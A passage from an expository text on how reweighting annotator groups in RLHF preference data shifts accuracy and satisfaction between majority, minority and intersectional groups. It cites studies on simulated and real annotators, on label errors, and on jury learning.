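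The loss of precision grows steeply as a group gets scarcer. If the minority supplied only 5 of the 100 judgments, each would have to count 19 times to give the groups equal weight, and the effective sample size would be 19. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, studied this problem in seven rounds of an international survey on attitudes to AI, each with about 1,000 respondents from 50 to 70 countries. Weighting the respondents to match the world by country, gender and age kept about a third of the precision. After a further correction for respondents who could not be matched to population data, the average effective sample size was 189 per round. Matching by country and by urban or rural residence reduced it to about 96, because online surveys reach so few rural people. Hadfield and Konya add that extreme weights make results more sensitive to outliers, and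 that no weight can help a group with no respondents.

### Weighting, copying and collecting

A developer can give the two groups equal influence in several ways. Every method in the table produces a fitted preference of 50% in the example, so the majority's expected position is the same under each. The methods differ in how much information supports that 50% estimate.

| Method | Judgments used | Effective sample size |
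|---|---|---|
| Discard 60 majority judgments | 40 | 40 |
| Count or copy each minority judgment four times | 100 | 64 |
| Collect 20 more from the minority and count all 40 twice | 120 | 107 |
| Collect 60 more from the minority | 160 | 160 |

The first 20 new judgments from the scarce group raise the effective sample size by 43, because they add information and also reduce the weight on the existing ones. Collecting them takes money and time, and the developer may not find enough annotators from some groups.

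Copying judgments is simple and can work well when those available are typical of the group. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated annotators who labelled 3,000 tweets as offensive or not. Half the annotators were more easily offended than the others. The researchers deleted half of this group's labels, copied the group's remaining labels to restore the balance, and trained a classifier on the result. It estimated the share of annotators who found each tweet offensive about as accurately as a classifier trained on the original, balanced labels.

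The model's accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts barely changed, whichever set of labels was used. As with the tipping point, the likely reason is that moving a probability from 74% to 63% leaves it above 50%, so the verdict stays the same. Copying did not help with hate speech in general, where positive labels were rare, but showed signs of helping with ambiguous tweets. The simulation was also easier than real annotation because the remaining labels were a random half of the originals, whereas the few members of a group who sign up for annotation work may differ from the rest of the group.

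Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that multiplying a comparison's loss by four is equivalent to drawing it four times as often, provided each training step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, where the two methods behave differently. With upweighting, about one in nine batches of ten contains no minority comparison, and each minority comparison that does appear counts four times as much. Drawing from both groups equally often reduces the share of batches with no minority comparison to about one in a thousand. In translation experiments with one common and one rare language pair, Li and colleagues found that the model learned the rare pair faster with resampling but was more likely to overfit, memorising the few examples it saw repeatedly. Given enough training, the two methods reached about the same loss.

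Oversampling rare languages heavily at first and then returning to the original proportions improved translation into them by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while common languages lost only 0.2. Common languages lost 1.5 points more when the oversampling continued throughout training. This schedule would probably not transfer to groups that disagree. A model can learn Romanian without unlearning French, but a reward model that finishes training on the original 80/20 mix will drift back towards a 74% preference for A.

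A developer can also weight individual comparisons instead of whole groups. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this with a small, trusted target dataset. Their method calculates how the trained reward model's loss on the target data would change if each training comparison counted slightly more, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats. They trained on 155,000 comparisons from LM Arena and used questions in science, mathematics and coding as the target. The learned weights brought the loss on new target questions down to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three methods that discard unhelpful comparisons.

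Driss and colleagues also tested how best to use a limited supply of target data. Using 250 comparisons to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data worked better than adding them all to the training data, at every amount they tried. This suggests that a developer with a few thousand new comparisons from an underrepresented group could benefit from keeping some back to find out which existing comparisons predict that group's preferences. But the study tested subject areas, not groups of annotators. A developer who used one group's judgments as the target would be choosing weights to suit that group alone, and the target loss would not measure any harm to the others.

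## Measured losses of majority groups

Few experiments have compared how a majority fares before and after a minority's annotations are given more weight. The experiments that give exact figures for both groups used simulated annotators and measured accuracy for each group. Studies with real annotators come closer to measuring whether people like the answers, but most either leave out the majority or don't report the size of its loss.

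### Changing the mix of users

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues ran an early test in which they prompted GPT-4 to act as annotators from two groups with different tastes. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. They fitted a single reward model to the pooled comparisons at each of several ratios of majority to minority users. The last column below is the accuracy for a population in which the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, calculated as 10/11 of the majority's accuracy plus 1/11 of the minority's.

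| Majority users per minority user | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy in a 10:1 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 70.6% |
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 67.1% |

Changing the mix from ten majority users per minority user to equal numbers lowered accuracy for the majority by 4.8 points and raised it for the minority by 28.4. Averaged over everyone in a 10:1 population, accuracy falls by 1.8 points, because the majority has ten times as many people. Chakraborty and colleagues instead give the two groups equal weight, and their average rises from 56.8% to 68.6%.

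The majority lost accuracy only in the last step. From 10:1 to 2:1, its accuracy rose slightly, while the minority's rose by 6.8 points. This is roughly what one would expect from the tipping point.

At 10:1 the model did worse than a coin toss on the minority's choices, so the two groups must often have preferred opposite answers. On such pairs, every judgment the model gets right for one group is wrong for the other. But the minority gained about six points for each point the majority lost, so the model must also have improved on pairs where the groups agreed. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the figures imply that a net 17% or so of pairs switched from the majority's side to the minority's, and a further 12% went from wrong to right for both. The majority's loss on the disputed pairs would then be much larger than its net loss.

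The improvement on agreed pairs may come from extra data. Each group has 30 training users, so a 10:1 mix can include at most three from the minority, while an equal mix can include all 30. Upweighting three people's judgments instead adds no new information, so the majority could lose more than it did here.

The test was also small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.4, which would fit 250 test comparisons per group. The majority's loss would then be 12 comparisons, which chance could produce, while the minority's gain would be 71. The loss may also not have affected the answers of policies the researchers trained on these reward models. When GPT-4 judged answers to 50 prompts, the majority's win rate against the starting model was 55% with the 10:1 mix and 56% with the equal one.

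### Small weights and extreme ones

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested upweighting directly, as one of the simpler baselines for a method meant to help minorities without harming anyone else. Every model they tested was a personalised reward model, which takes in information about the user as well as the prompt and the answer, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. Their model learned a code for each user and also received examples of responses that user had liked.

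Zhao and colleagues simulated users on two datasets. In DSP, each prompt comes with five answers, which are academic, business, entertainment, literary and plain. They created 500 users who each always prefer one of the five types. Academic users made up 60% and business users 25%. The other three groups, at 5% each, formed the minority.

In Personal-LLM, each prompt has eight answers, each scored by ten existing reward models. The researchers created 100 simulated users by giving each a random mixture of the ten models' scores, then paired each user's highest-scoring answer with their lowest-scoring one. For each user, they calculated how often the other 99 would have made the same choices. The 15 users with the lowest agreement formed the minority.

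Zhao and colleagues multiplied the minority's loss by 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3, which raised its group weight from 15% to between 16% and 19%. On DSP, minority accuracy rose from 69.67% to 72.73%, while majority accuracy fell from 78.40% to 76.38%. Because the majority is much larger, the model got nearly four more majority judgments wrong for each additional minority judgment it got right, and overall accuracy fell from 77.09% to 75.83%. On Personal-LLM, accuracy rose for both groups, from 70.33% to 73.33% for the minority and from 89.29% to 90.12% for the majority.

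Neither result is strong evidence about upweighting in general. Of the weights that made accuracy more equal between users, the researchers reported the one with the highest majority accuracy, so other weights could have been worse for the majority. On Personal-LLM, accuracy rose by nine comparisons out of 300 for the minority and 14 out of 1,700 for the majority. The DSP test was larger, so its two-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. But a drop that large is surprising for such a small change in weight, and part of it may be ordinary variation between training runs.

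A second baseline kept the weights unchanged and added a penalty for unequal treatment of users. On Personal-LLM, it also raised each group's accuracy by about a point. On DSP, it was supposed to help the minority, but it lowered the minority's accuracy by half a point and raised the majority's by slightly more.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the personalised model further on the minority's data alone, which is the extreme case of upweighting. Minority accuracy rose to 82.73% on DSP and 86.67% on Personal-LLM. Majority accuracy fell to 74.47% on Personal-LLM and to 49.41% on DSP, which is no better than guessing. The model kept its codes for majority users, but the further training changed the parameters that all users share, and the codes no longer led to the right scores.

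### Why the two datasets differ

The users in DSP disagree by design. When an academic user compares two answers, the rejected answer comes from one of the other four styles, chosen at random, and minority users prefer three of those four. In about three-quarters of these comparisons, the academic user, who belongs to the majority, therefore rejects a style that some minority user prefers. Training the model to favour literary answers will hurt academic users unless the model distinguishes between the two kinds of user.

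In Personal-LLM, each comparison is between a user's best and worst answers out of eight. The ten reward models that determine the users' preferences all do well on the same benchmark, so they probably agree about many answers that are clearly good or bad. Giving minority comparisons more weight can then teach the model being trained preferences that the majority shares.

Zhao and colleagues' results for an ordinary reward model with no information about users give some support to this explanation. The model predicted 57% of the minority's choices on Personal-LLM but only 31% on DSP. A result that far below 50% means the minority on DSP mostly wanted the opposite of what the model had learned from everyone together.

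The results for personalised models may not carry over to the shared models that most of this debate is about. A shared model has to put either the academic or the literary answer first for everybody, while a personalised model can at least partly avoid that choice. Academic users outnumber literary ones twelve to one on DSP, so multiplying the minority's loss by 1.3 would reverse hardly any rankings, and neither group would notice much. A multiplier above twelve would reverse the ranking of the two styles, so every such pair would be ranked wrongly for academic users.

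Both datasets also simplify people. Real users don't prefer literary answers to every question. In Personal-LLM, the researchers drew the mixtures so that nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model. The 100 users therefore hold only about ten distinct opinions, and the 15 in the minority probably hold just a few of these. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a human check as a limitation.

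### When real people choose the model

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested how different groups fare when some people choose a model for everyone. They drew panels at random from their census-matched American and British samples and treated the model each panel had rated highest on average as its choice. They then calculated how well that model suited the whole national sample, people who were not male, people who were not white, and people under 45. They measured welfare in two ways: the average rating people gave the model, and how often people rated it above the other models they saw in the opening turn of a conversation.

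Four of the seven kinds of panel were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. The other three had 100 members who were all men, all white, or all 45 and over. Kirk and colleagues drew each kind many times and compared the full range of results. They call one kind better than another only if it is at least as likely to reach every level of welfare, a stricter test than having a higher average.

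Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that suited people outside that group less well. In the United States, all-male panels did worse for the whole population than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels, however, appeared to do better than representative ones for the population overall but worse for people who were not white.

The last result implies a loss for white people, who are most of the American sample. If an all-white panel is better for the sample as a whole but worse for everyone who isn't white, it must be better for white people. Replacing it with a representative panel therefore makes white people worse off on average and others better off. Kirk and colleagues rank the panels but don't report an average loss in rating points. The loss is also relative to an all-white panel, which gives white people more influence than their numbers justify.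 White people still have most of the seats on a representative panel, so the advantage they lose came from excluding others.

Smaller representative panels were more likely to choose a model with low average welfare. Upweighting may carry a similar risk, because heavy weights on a few people reduce the effective sample size. This makes the choice of model noisier, which can hurt both the majority and underrepresented annotators.

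There is also a limit to how much any majority could lose from reweighting, because many of its members would be dissatisfied anyway. In the study's American sample, before any reweighting, the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside up to three others. Men, white people and older people disagree among themselves, so a model chosen by their own group can still disappoint many of them.

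These ratings come from people who had read the answers, so they are better evidence about satisfaction than a reward model's accuracy. But the panels chose among 21 finished models from 2023, all instructed to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, and nobody trained a model on a panel's preferences. Training could produce larger losses, because it can shift a model towards one group's taste by much more than two commercial chatbots differ. It could also produce smaller losses if a trained model can combine qualities that different groups like.

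### Training on one group's feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' judgments in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five responses to prompts about gender. They generated the responses with an open model that had no safety training, so that some would be offensive. Participants rated each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

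Men rated the same responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Ali and colleagues then used Direct Preference Optimization to train separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with equal amounts of data from each side. They repeated this with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results for toxicity and emotional awareness.

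Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. Models trained on white participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' feedback. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences, but they are small given that each comparison replaces all of one group's judgments with another's. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's feedback.

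Disagreement within the groups probably explains part of this. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Each group's training data therefore contains many of the same conflicts, so swapping one group's data for another's has less effect than the difference between their average opinions would suggest.

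How the developers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, but using only the majority's verdict on each response lowered it by 0.158. Majority voting leaves at most one verdict per response, so having less data could explain some of the gap. But averaging also leaves one value per response, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229. It seems that outvoted raters contributed useful information, and that a model can improve by a common standard when they have more influence.

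These results don't show whether any group lost, because Ali and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate the trained models. GPT-4o-mini rated them instead, by a standard that may differ from the participants', and its ratings matched those of human experts 85% of the time. Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so they might not agree with GPT-4o-mini's lower scores for the models trained on their feedback. Members of a majority group might like a change of 0.05 on this scale, dislike it, or not notice it.

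### Repairs without a figure for the majority

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of nine finished reward models with PRISM participants' ratings and calculated group accuracy for every demographic group. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups ranged from 8 to 16 points for religion and from 1 to 6 for gender, depending on the model. The gap for religion is wide partly because there are many religious categories, some with few members, which pushes the extremes further apart.

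To narrow these gaps, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group. They then took pairs of these answers to which a reward model gave very different scores, and trained it further to minimise

(1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (distance from the original parameters)²

A λ of 1 would leave the model unchanged. With λ at 0, the model could reach the minimum by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless. Values in between make scores more equal but leave the model less able to tell good answers from bad.

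The average gap between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. Accuracy on a standard benchmark also fell, by 4.6 points in the first model and 8.6 in the second, averaged over the benchmark's four parts (ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning). Li and colleagues write that the reward models afterwards better matched the groups they had served poorly, and that some well-matched groups, often majorities, may have lost slightly. They give no figure for either change in their discussion.

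The benchmark results suggest that the majority's loss may be more than slight, and that other groups may lose too. Groups are unlikely to disagree much about whether reasoning is correct. If the repaired model is less able to recognise correct reasoning, everyone who uses the resulting policy for reasoning questions, including minorities, could get worse answers. The gap between groups can also narrow even if every group loses, provided the best-matched groups lose most. The repair also equalises scores for opinions that GPT-4o wrote on behalf of each group, which may not be what members of those groups want to read.

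*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* and its anonymous earlier version, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained separate reward models on PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They excluded participants from the United States and the United Kingdom because these represent majority opinion, so neither version measures majority losses. PRISM has large census-matched samples from both countries, so those losses would have been easy to test.

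For the seven countries, the gains depended on the initial reward model. A small, older model predicted 58.6% of participants' choices on average. Further training on each country's own data raised this to 62.1%, and the method described earlier, which discounts a country's sharpest disagreements with the original model, raised it to 63.4% after tuning. A larger, more recent model started at 62.6%, and no version of the method raised it above 63.0%. Training the older model on South Africans' own data lowered its accuracy for them from 64.1% to 61.8%.

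One of the comparisons gives a hint of what the majority might lose. The researchers trained some models only on pairs where a country's participants disagreed with the original model, to focus on what was distinctive about those participants. In testing, these models got 63% of such pairs right, compared with 27% for models trained on all of a country's data, but their accuracy on all of the country's choices fell to 46.9%. These figures imply that on the remaining pairs, where participants and the original model agreed, models trained on all the data got about 87% right and models trained only on disagreements got about 36% right.

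The result resembles what happened when Zhao and colleagues trained on minority data alone. A model trained only on the points of conflict also changes on other points, and it loses preferences that both sides shared. The comparison is imperfect, because the original model is not the same as the majority, and nobody would deploy a reward model that does worse than chance for its own users.

### Points gained for points lost

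The table shows the changes for majority and minority groups side by side. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points. For the country models, the first figure is for the more recent reward model and the second is for the older one.

| Change | Whose judgments | Measure | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratio from 10:1 to 2:1 | Simulated | Accuracy | +1.2 | +6.8 |
| User ratio from 10:1 to 1:1 | Simulated | Accuracy | −4.8 | +28.4 |
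| Upweighting, Personal-LLM | Simulated | Accuracy | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| Upweighting, DSP | Simulated | Accuracy | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| Minority data only, Personal-LLM | Simulated | Accuracy | −14.8 | +16.3 |
| Minority data only, DSP | Simulated | Accuracy | −29.0 | +13.1 |
| Equal scores for groups' opinions | Real | Accuracy | Possible slight loss | Gain |
| Separate models for seven countries | Real | Accuracy | Not tested | +0.5 and +4.9 |
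| Representative panel instead of all-white | Real | Satisfaction | Loss | Gain |
| One group's feedback instead of another's | Real | GPT-4o-mini's scores | Not tested | Not tested |

Where both changes are known, it is possible to calculate how large the minority must be for average accuracy to rise. If the minority's share of the population is s, the average changes by s × (minority's gain) − (1 − s) × (majority's loss), which is positive when

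s > loss / (loss + gain)

Moving from 10:1 to 1:1 raises average accuracy if the minority makes up more than 14% of users. A group that supplies a tenth of the comparisons but makes up a fifth of the users would exceed that threshold. For upweighting on DSP, the threshold is 40%, far above the minority's actual 15%. For training on minority data alone, it is 48% on Personal-LLM and 69% on DSP, so on DSP the group would have to be a majority.

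In these simulations, average accuracy gives the strongest reason to upweight a group when its share of the data is well below its share of the users. If the data already match the population, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, upweighting can raise the average only if it improves predictions for both groups or gains the minority several points for every point the majority loses. A developer might still accept a lower average because the minority started so far behind. On DSP, upweighting narrowed the gap between the groups from 8.7 points to 3.7.

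## Losers other than the majority

The experiments so far divide people into a majority and a minority, so any harm from giving the minority more weight shows up in the majority's results. With three groups, the majority can be no worse off on average while another group, which never had more than its fair share of influence, is harmed.

### A group that never had too much weight

Suppose the annotators mirror the population. The largest group is 60% of people and splits evenly between answers A and B. A second group (30%) prefers A, and a third (10%) prefers B. A therefore has 30% + 30% = 60% support, and a policy trained with no KL penalty always writes A.

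If the developer counts each judgment from the smallest group four times, the weights become 60, 30 and 40. Support for A falls to 60/130, or 46%, so the policy switches to B.

| Group | Share of people | Get the answer they prefer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided between A and B | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers A | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Prefers B | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 40% |

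The largest group's average satisfaction doesn't change, although the half that used to get its preferred answer no longer does, and the other half now does. The 30% group loses entirely. Its share of the weight was exactly fair but has dropped to 23%, which is too little. A developer who checked only the largest group and the upweighted one would find a big gain and no loss.

With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the switch is less complete, but A still falls from 98% of answers to 18%. Much of this drop depends on which groups lost weight. Multiplying one group's judgments reduces every other group's share in proportion. If the developer raised the smallest group to the same 31% but took the extra weight only from the largest group, support for A would be 49.6%, and the policy would write A 46% of the time. The largest group would be no worse off on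 average, because its members disagree about which answer is better.

### When errors move onto a small group

A minority can also lose more from reweighting than a majority would in the same position. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, showed this with simulated data on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has an illness. Each dataset contained 10,000 people in two groups. The outcome occurred in 10% of one group. The other group made up either a fifth or half of the people, and its rate was about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. The researchers simulated each of the six combinations 3,000 times, trained classifiers on 70% of the data, with and without weights, and tested them on the rest.

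The weights came from a common fairness method that removes any statistical link between group and outcome in the training data. If 13.5% of cases are positive in a 20% minority and 10% are positive among everyone else, the overall rate is 10.7%. Each positive case in the minority then gets a weight of 10.7/13.5, or about 0.79, and each negative case in the minority gets slightly more than 1.

Reweighting made the classifier predict fewer positive cases in whichever group had the higher rate. With logistic regression, positive predictions fell by 0.4 percentage points if that group was the majority and by 1.5 points if it was the minority. The share of real cases that the classifier missed rose by 2.0 points for the majority and by 6.1 points for the minority, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups in missed cases narrowed, but roughly three-quarters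 of the narrowing came from the minority's results getting worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

These weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's rate. After reweighting, five other kinds of classifier also missed more cases when the group with the higher rate was a minority than when it was a majority.

The study tested classifiers, not reward models, and weighted people by group and outcome together rather than by group alone, so the minority's positive cases lost influence while its negative cases gained some. The classifiers also received each person's group as an input, which a shared reward model does not. We can therefore learn little about RLHF from the size of the losses. But pulling groups towards a common average may still move small groups furthest, and the shift is easy to miss if overall accuracy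 stays steady. Whether such a shift does harm also depends on whether the labels are correct, as they were in the simulation. If doctors had overlooked many of a group's real cases, its recorded rate would be too low, and reweighting could bring the predictions closer to the truth.

### Outvoted inside the favoured group

A group weight strengthens the group's average opinion, which can hurt members who don't share it. In the earlier two-group example, one in ten of the minority's judgments favours A. If weighting the minority heavily switches the policy from A to B, minority members who prefer A lose the answer they wanted.

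*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* also tested giving extra weight to the comparisons in which a country's participants disagreed most strongly with the original reward model. With the older reward model, average accuracy on the seven countries' own choices fell to 56.6%, from 62.1% when every comparison counted equally. Australia's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 47.5%, while Chile's stayed the same. With the newer model, the average fell by about one point. Annotators' mistakes may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but the paper also warns that treating a country as one group can hide the views of minorities inside it.

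People who belong to two underrepresented groups can lose even when both groups gain weight. Imagine 100 annotators:

- 60 younger men, of whom 48 prefer A
- 20 younger women, who all prefer B
- 15 older men, who all prefer B
- 5 older women, who all prefer A

Answer A starts with 53% support. The developer doubles the weight of women and of older people, so each older woman counts four times. The weights add up to 150, of which A's supporters hold 68, so its support falls to 45%. The older women preferred A, and they lose it despite having the highest weight per person, because the younger women and older men together gained more weight than they did.

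The developer could treat older women as a separate group, but groups quickly become tiny as more traits are added, which lowers the effective sample size. The toxicity dataset used in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* contains 2,535 combinations of demographic traits.

Combinations of traits do seem to matter for real annotators. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings when each trait had a separate effect, and 6.9% when the statistical model also allowed traits to interact. For example, political differences were larger among annotators who had experienced online toxicity. Both figures are low partly because most of the variation came from the requests themselves, whose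 features explained 27.3%.

### How much a label says about a person

How many members of a favoured group lose depends on how closely the group's label tracks what they want. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict how 2,614 annotators rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. Adding annotators' age, gender, race and education to the input barely improved predictions for people outside the training data. These details did improve predictions for annotators in the training data, but mainly because an unusual combination of traits identified an individual.

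Those were ratings of tweets, emails and other texts, but choices between AI answers give a similar result. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A model with no information about the participant was right 65.8% of the time. Adding demographics and experience with language models lowered its accuracy by 0.55 points, and the most useful personal information raised it by only 0.13 points.

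Participants did have stable individual tastes, most clearly in how much they liked long answers. Length also divided annotators in two other preference datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read samples of comparisons on which those annotators disagreed, and concluded that more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. Length played a part in about four in ten. Every demographic group probably includes people who want shorter answers, so demographic weights can do little for them.

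Other studies find that demographic labels matter more, at least for some traits and tasks. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. But rankings can exaggerate such differences because models with nearly equal scores change places easily. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports strong demographic effects on judgments of toxicity and politeness but weak effects on judgments of whether conversations are safe. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), most links between people's demographics and how they labelled election posts were small. The strongest link, between political ideology and whether a person called a post speculation, was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

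These findings are compatible, because group membership can explain little of the variation in individual preferences even when group averages differ enough to change the model's answer. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second prefer A. The average is 50%, so the variance of individual choices is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, and group membership explains 4% of the total. If the first group supplies most of the comparisons, the policy favours A. If the developer then gives the second group more than half the weight, the policy favours B. Everyone who prefers A loses, including the two-fifths of them who belong to the second group, which the developer meant to help.

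Experiments with simulated annotators are likely to miss losses among members of the minority. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares real survey answers with those of language models asked to play the respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the simulated answers. The annotator groups that Chakraborty and colleagues created by prompting GPT-4 may likewise have much more uniform preferences than real groups. If so, giving more weight to a real minority would help fewer of its members, and harm more, than their experiments suggest.

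### When mistakes count several times

The favoured group as a whole can lose if its few annotators make mistakes, because upweighting gives those mistakes more weight too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in PRISM and PluriHarms who had rated the same or very similar items more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although only the wording differed.

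Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings don't express a preference. People may answer because the task requires it, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The evidence for what causes inconsistent ratings is weaker than the evidence that they occur. For PRISM, the researchers sorted 44 cases by their own reading of the content, and acknowledge that others might sort them differently.

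The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, whereas random mistakes would mostly cancel out in a large enough group. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

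They found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent. Annotators from small groups are therefore probably no less reliable than others, but there are fewer of them to offset one another's errors. In the two-group example, counting each minority judgment six times lowers A to 4% of answers when β is 0.1, as most of the minority would want. But suppose the minority's 20 judgments come from five people, one of whom misreads the instructions and always picks the answer they like less. The minority's recorded preference for A then rises from 10% to 26%, the weighted average rises from 42% to 52%, and A makes up 65% of answers, so one person's mistake undoes the benefit for the whole group. A person with that much weight also has more to gain from deliberately misstating their preferences.

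Experiments with classifiers confirm that small groups are more sensitive to label errors. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped randomly chosen labels in data on subjects such as income and employment, then measured how far the predicted probabilities departed from the real frequencies in each group. The same error rate did more damage to the smallest group than to the largest, and flipping 5% of the training labels could significantly change the results for small groups. Training methods designed to tolerate errors protected a majority better than a minority that made up 30% of the data.

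These problems are a reason to collect more and better judgments instead of giving the existing ones more weight. If the minority's judgments came from 20 people and one of them misread the instructions, the policy would write A only about 10% of the time at the same weights. *Diverging Preferences* suggests that clearer requests would also remove some disagreements, since about a fifth of those in its samples arose because the two answers were based on different interpretations of the request. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023), a theoretical paper on classifiers, finds that adding cleaner examples from a disadvantaged group lowers both the group's rate of wrong labels and the model's error for that group. To check for mistakes, Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing annotators a small set of items twice, though they don't know how much checking would be enough.

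A developer who can't collect more data could weight each judgment separately, as Driss and colleagues did, so that errors count less. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a similar method for classifiers. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some training examples, the method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Mistakes are harder to identify in preference data, where an unusual judgment may be the sincere view of someone who disagrees with the rest of their group. Better data also can't resolve a real disagreement between groups. In the three-group example, the 30% group lost even though every annotator had reported their preference correctly.

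## Juries that assign influence by seat

A group weight normally applies to a whole dataset, and changing it means retraining the model. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed deciding, after training, who has influence. The method predicts how every annotator would judge a new item, then counts only the predictions for a chosen jury.

They built it to decide whether online comments are toxic, using a dataset in which five annotators rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

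### From twelve seats to a verdict

The method works as follows:

1. The developer trains a model to predict each annotator's ratings from the text of the comment, the annotator's identity, and traits such as gender, race and politics. Film recommendation services work in a similar way, combining a viewer's own record with the opinions of similar people.
2. Someone allocates twelve seats by trait. A seat might require a woman, or a Black woman who is politically conservative.
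3. The software fills each seat with a random annotator who meets its requirements.
4. The model predicts the twelve jurors' ratings, and the software averages them.
5. The software draws 100 juries in this way and takes the median of their averages. If the median is at least 1, the verdict is "toxic".

Taking the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result. The spread of the 100 averages shows how much the verdict depends on which members of a group fill its seats. The software doesn't allow a seat if the dataset has too few annotators who fit it.

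Over many draws, the typical jury's average is close to

(s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + …) / 12

where s₁ is the number of seats for group 1 and m₁ is the average rating the model predicts for its members. This is the weighted average from earlier sections, with each group's share of the seats as its group weight. Juries therefore have tipping points too.

The developer can see how much weight each group gets from its seats and can change it without retraining. Changing the seats doesn't alter the model's predictions for individual annotators. If a minority held all twelve seats, the majority would have no influence on the result, but the model could still predict what majority annotators think. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues trained a model further on minority data alone, it forgot much of what it had learned about the majority.

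### Changing the jury

Seats can also depend on the comment. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats are fixed and the other six go to women if the comment contains "#metoo" and to Black annotators if it contains "#blm". These conditional juries fit Coyne's view of annotators as evidence, because a group gets extra influence where its members are best placed to notice harm. Other groups give up seats only on those topics. But anyone who knew the keyword rule could change the jury by leaving out a hashtag. Gordon and colleagues suggest sorting comments by topic as an alternative.

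The software can also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. To turn "not toxic" into "toxic", it minimises

sum over groups of (new seats − old seats)²

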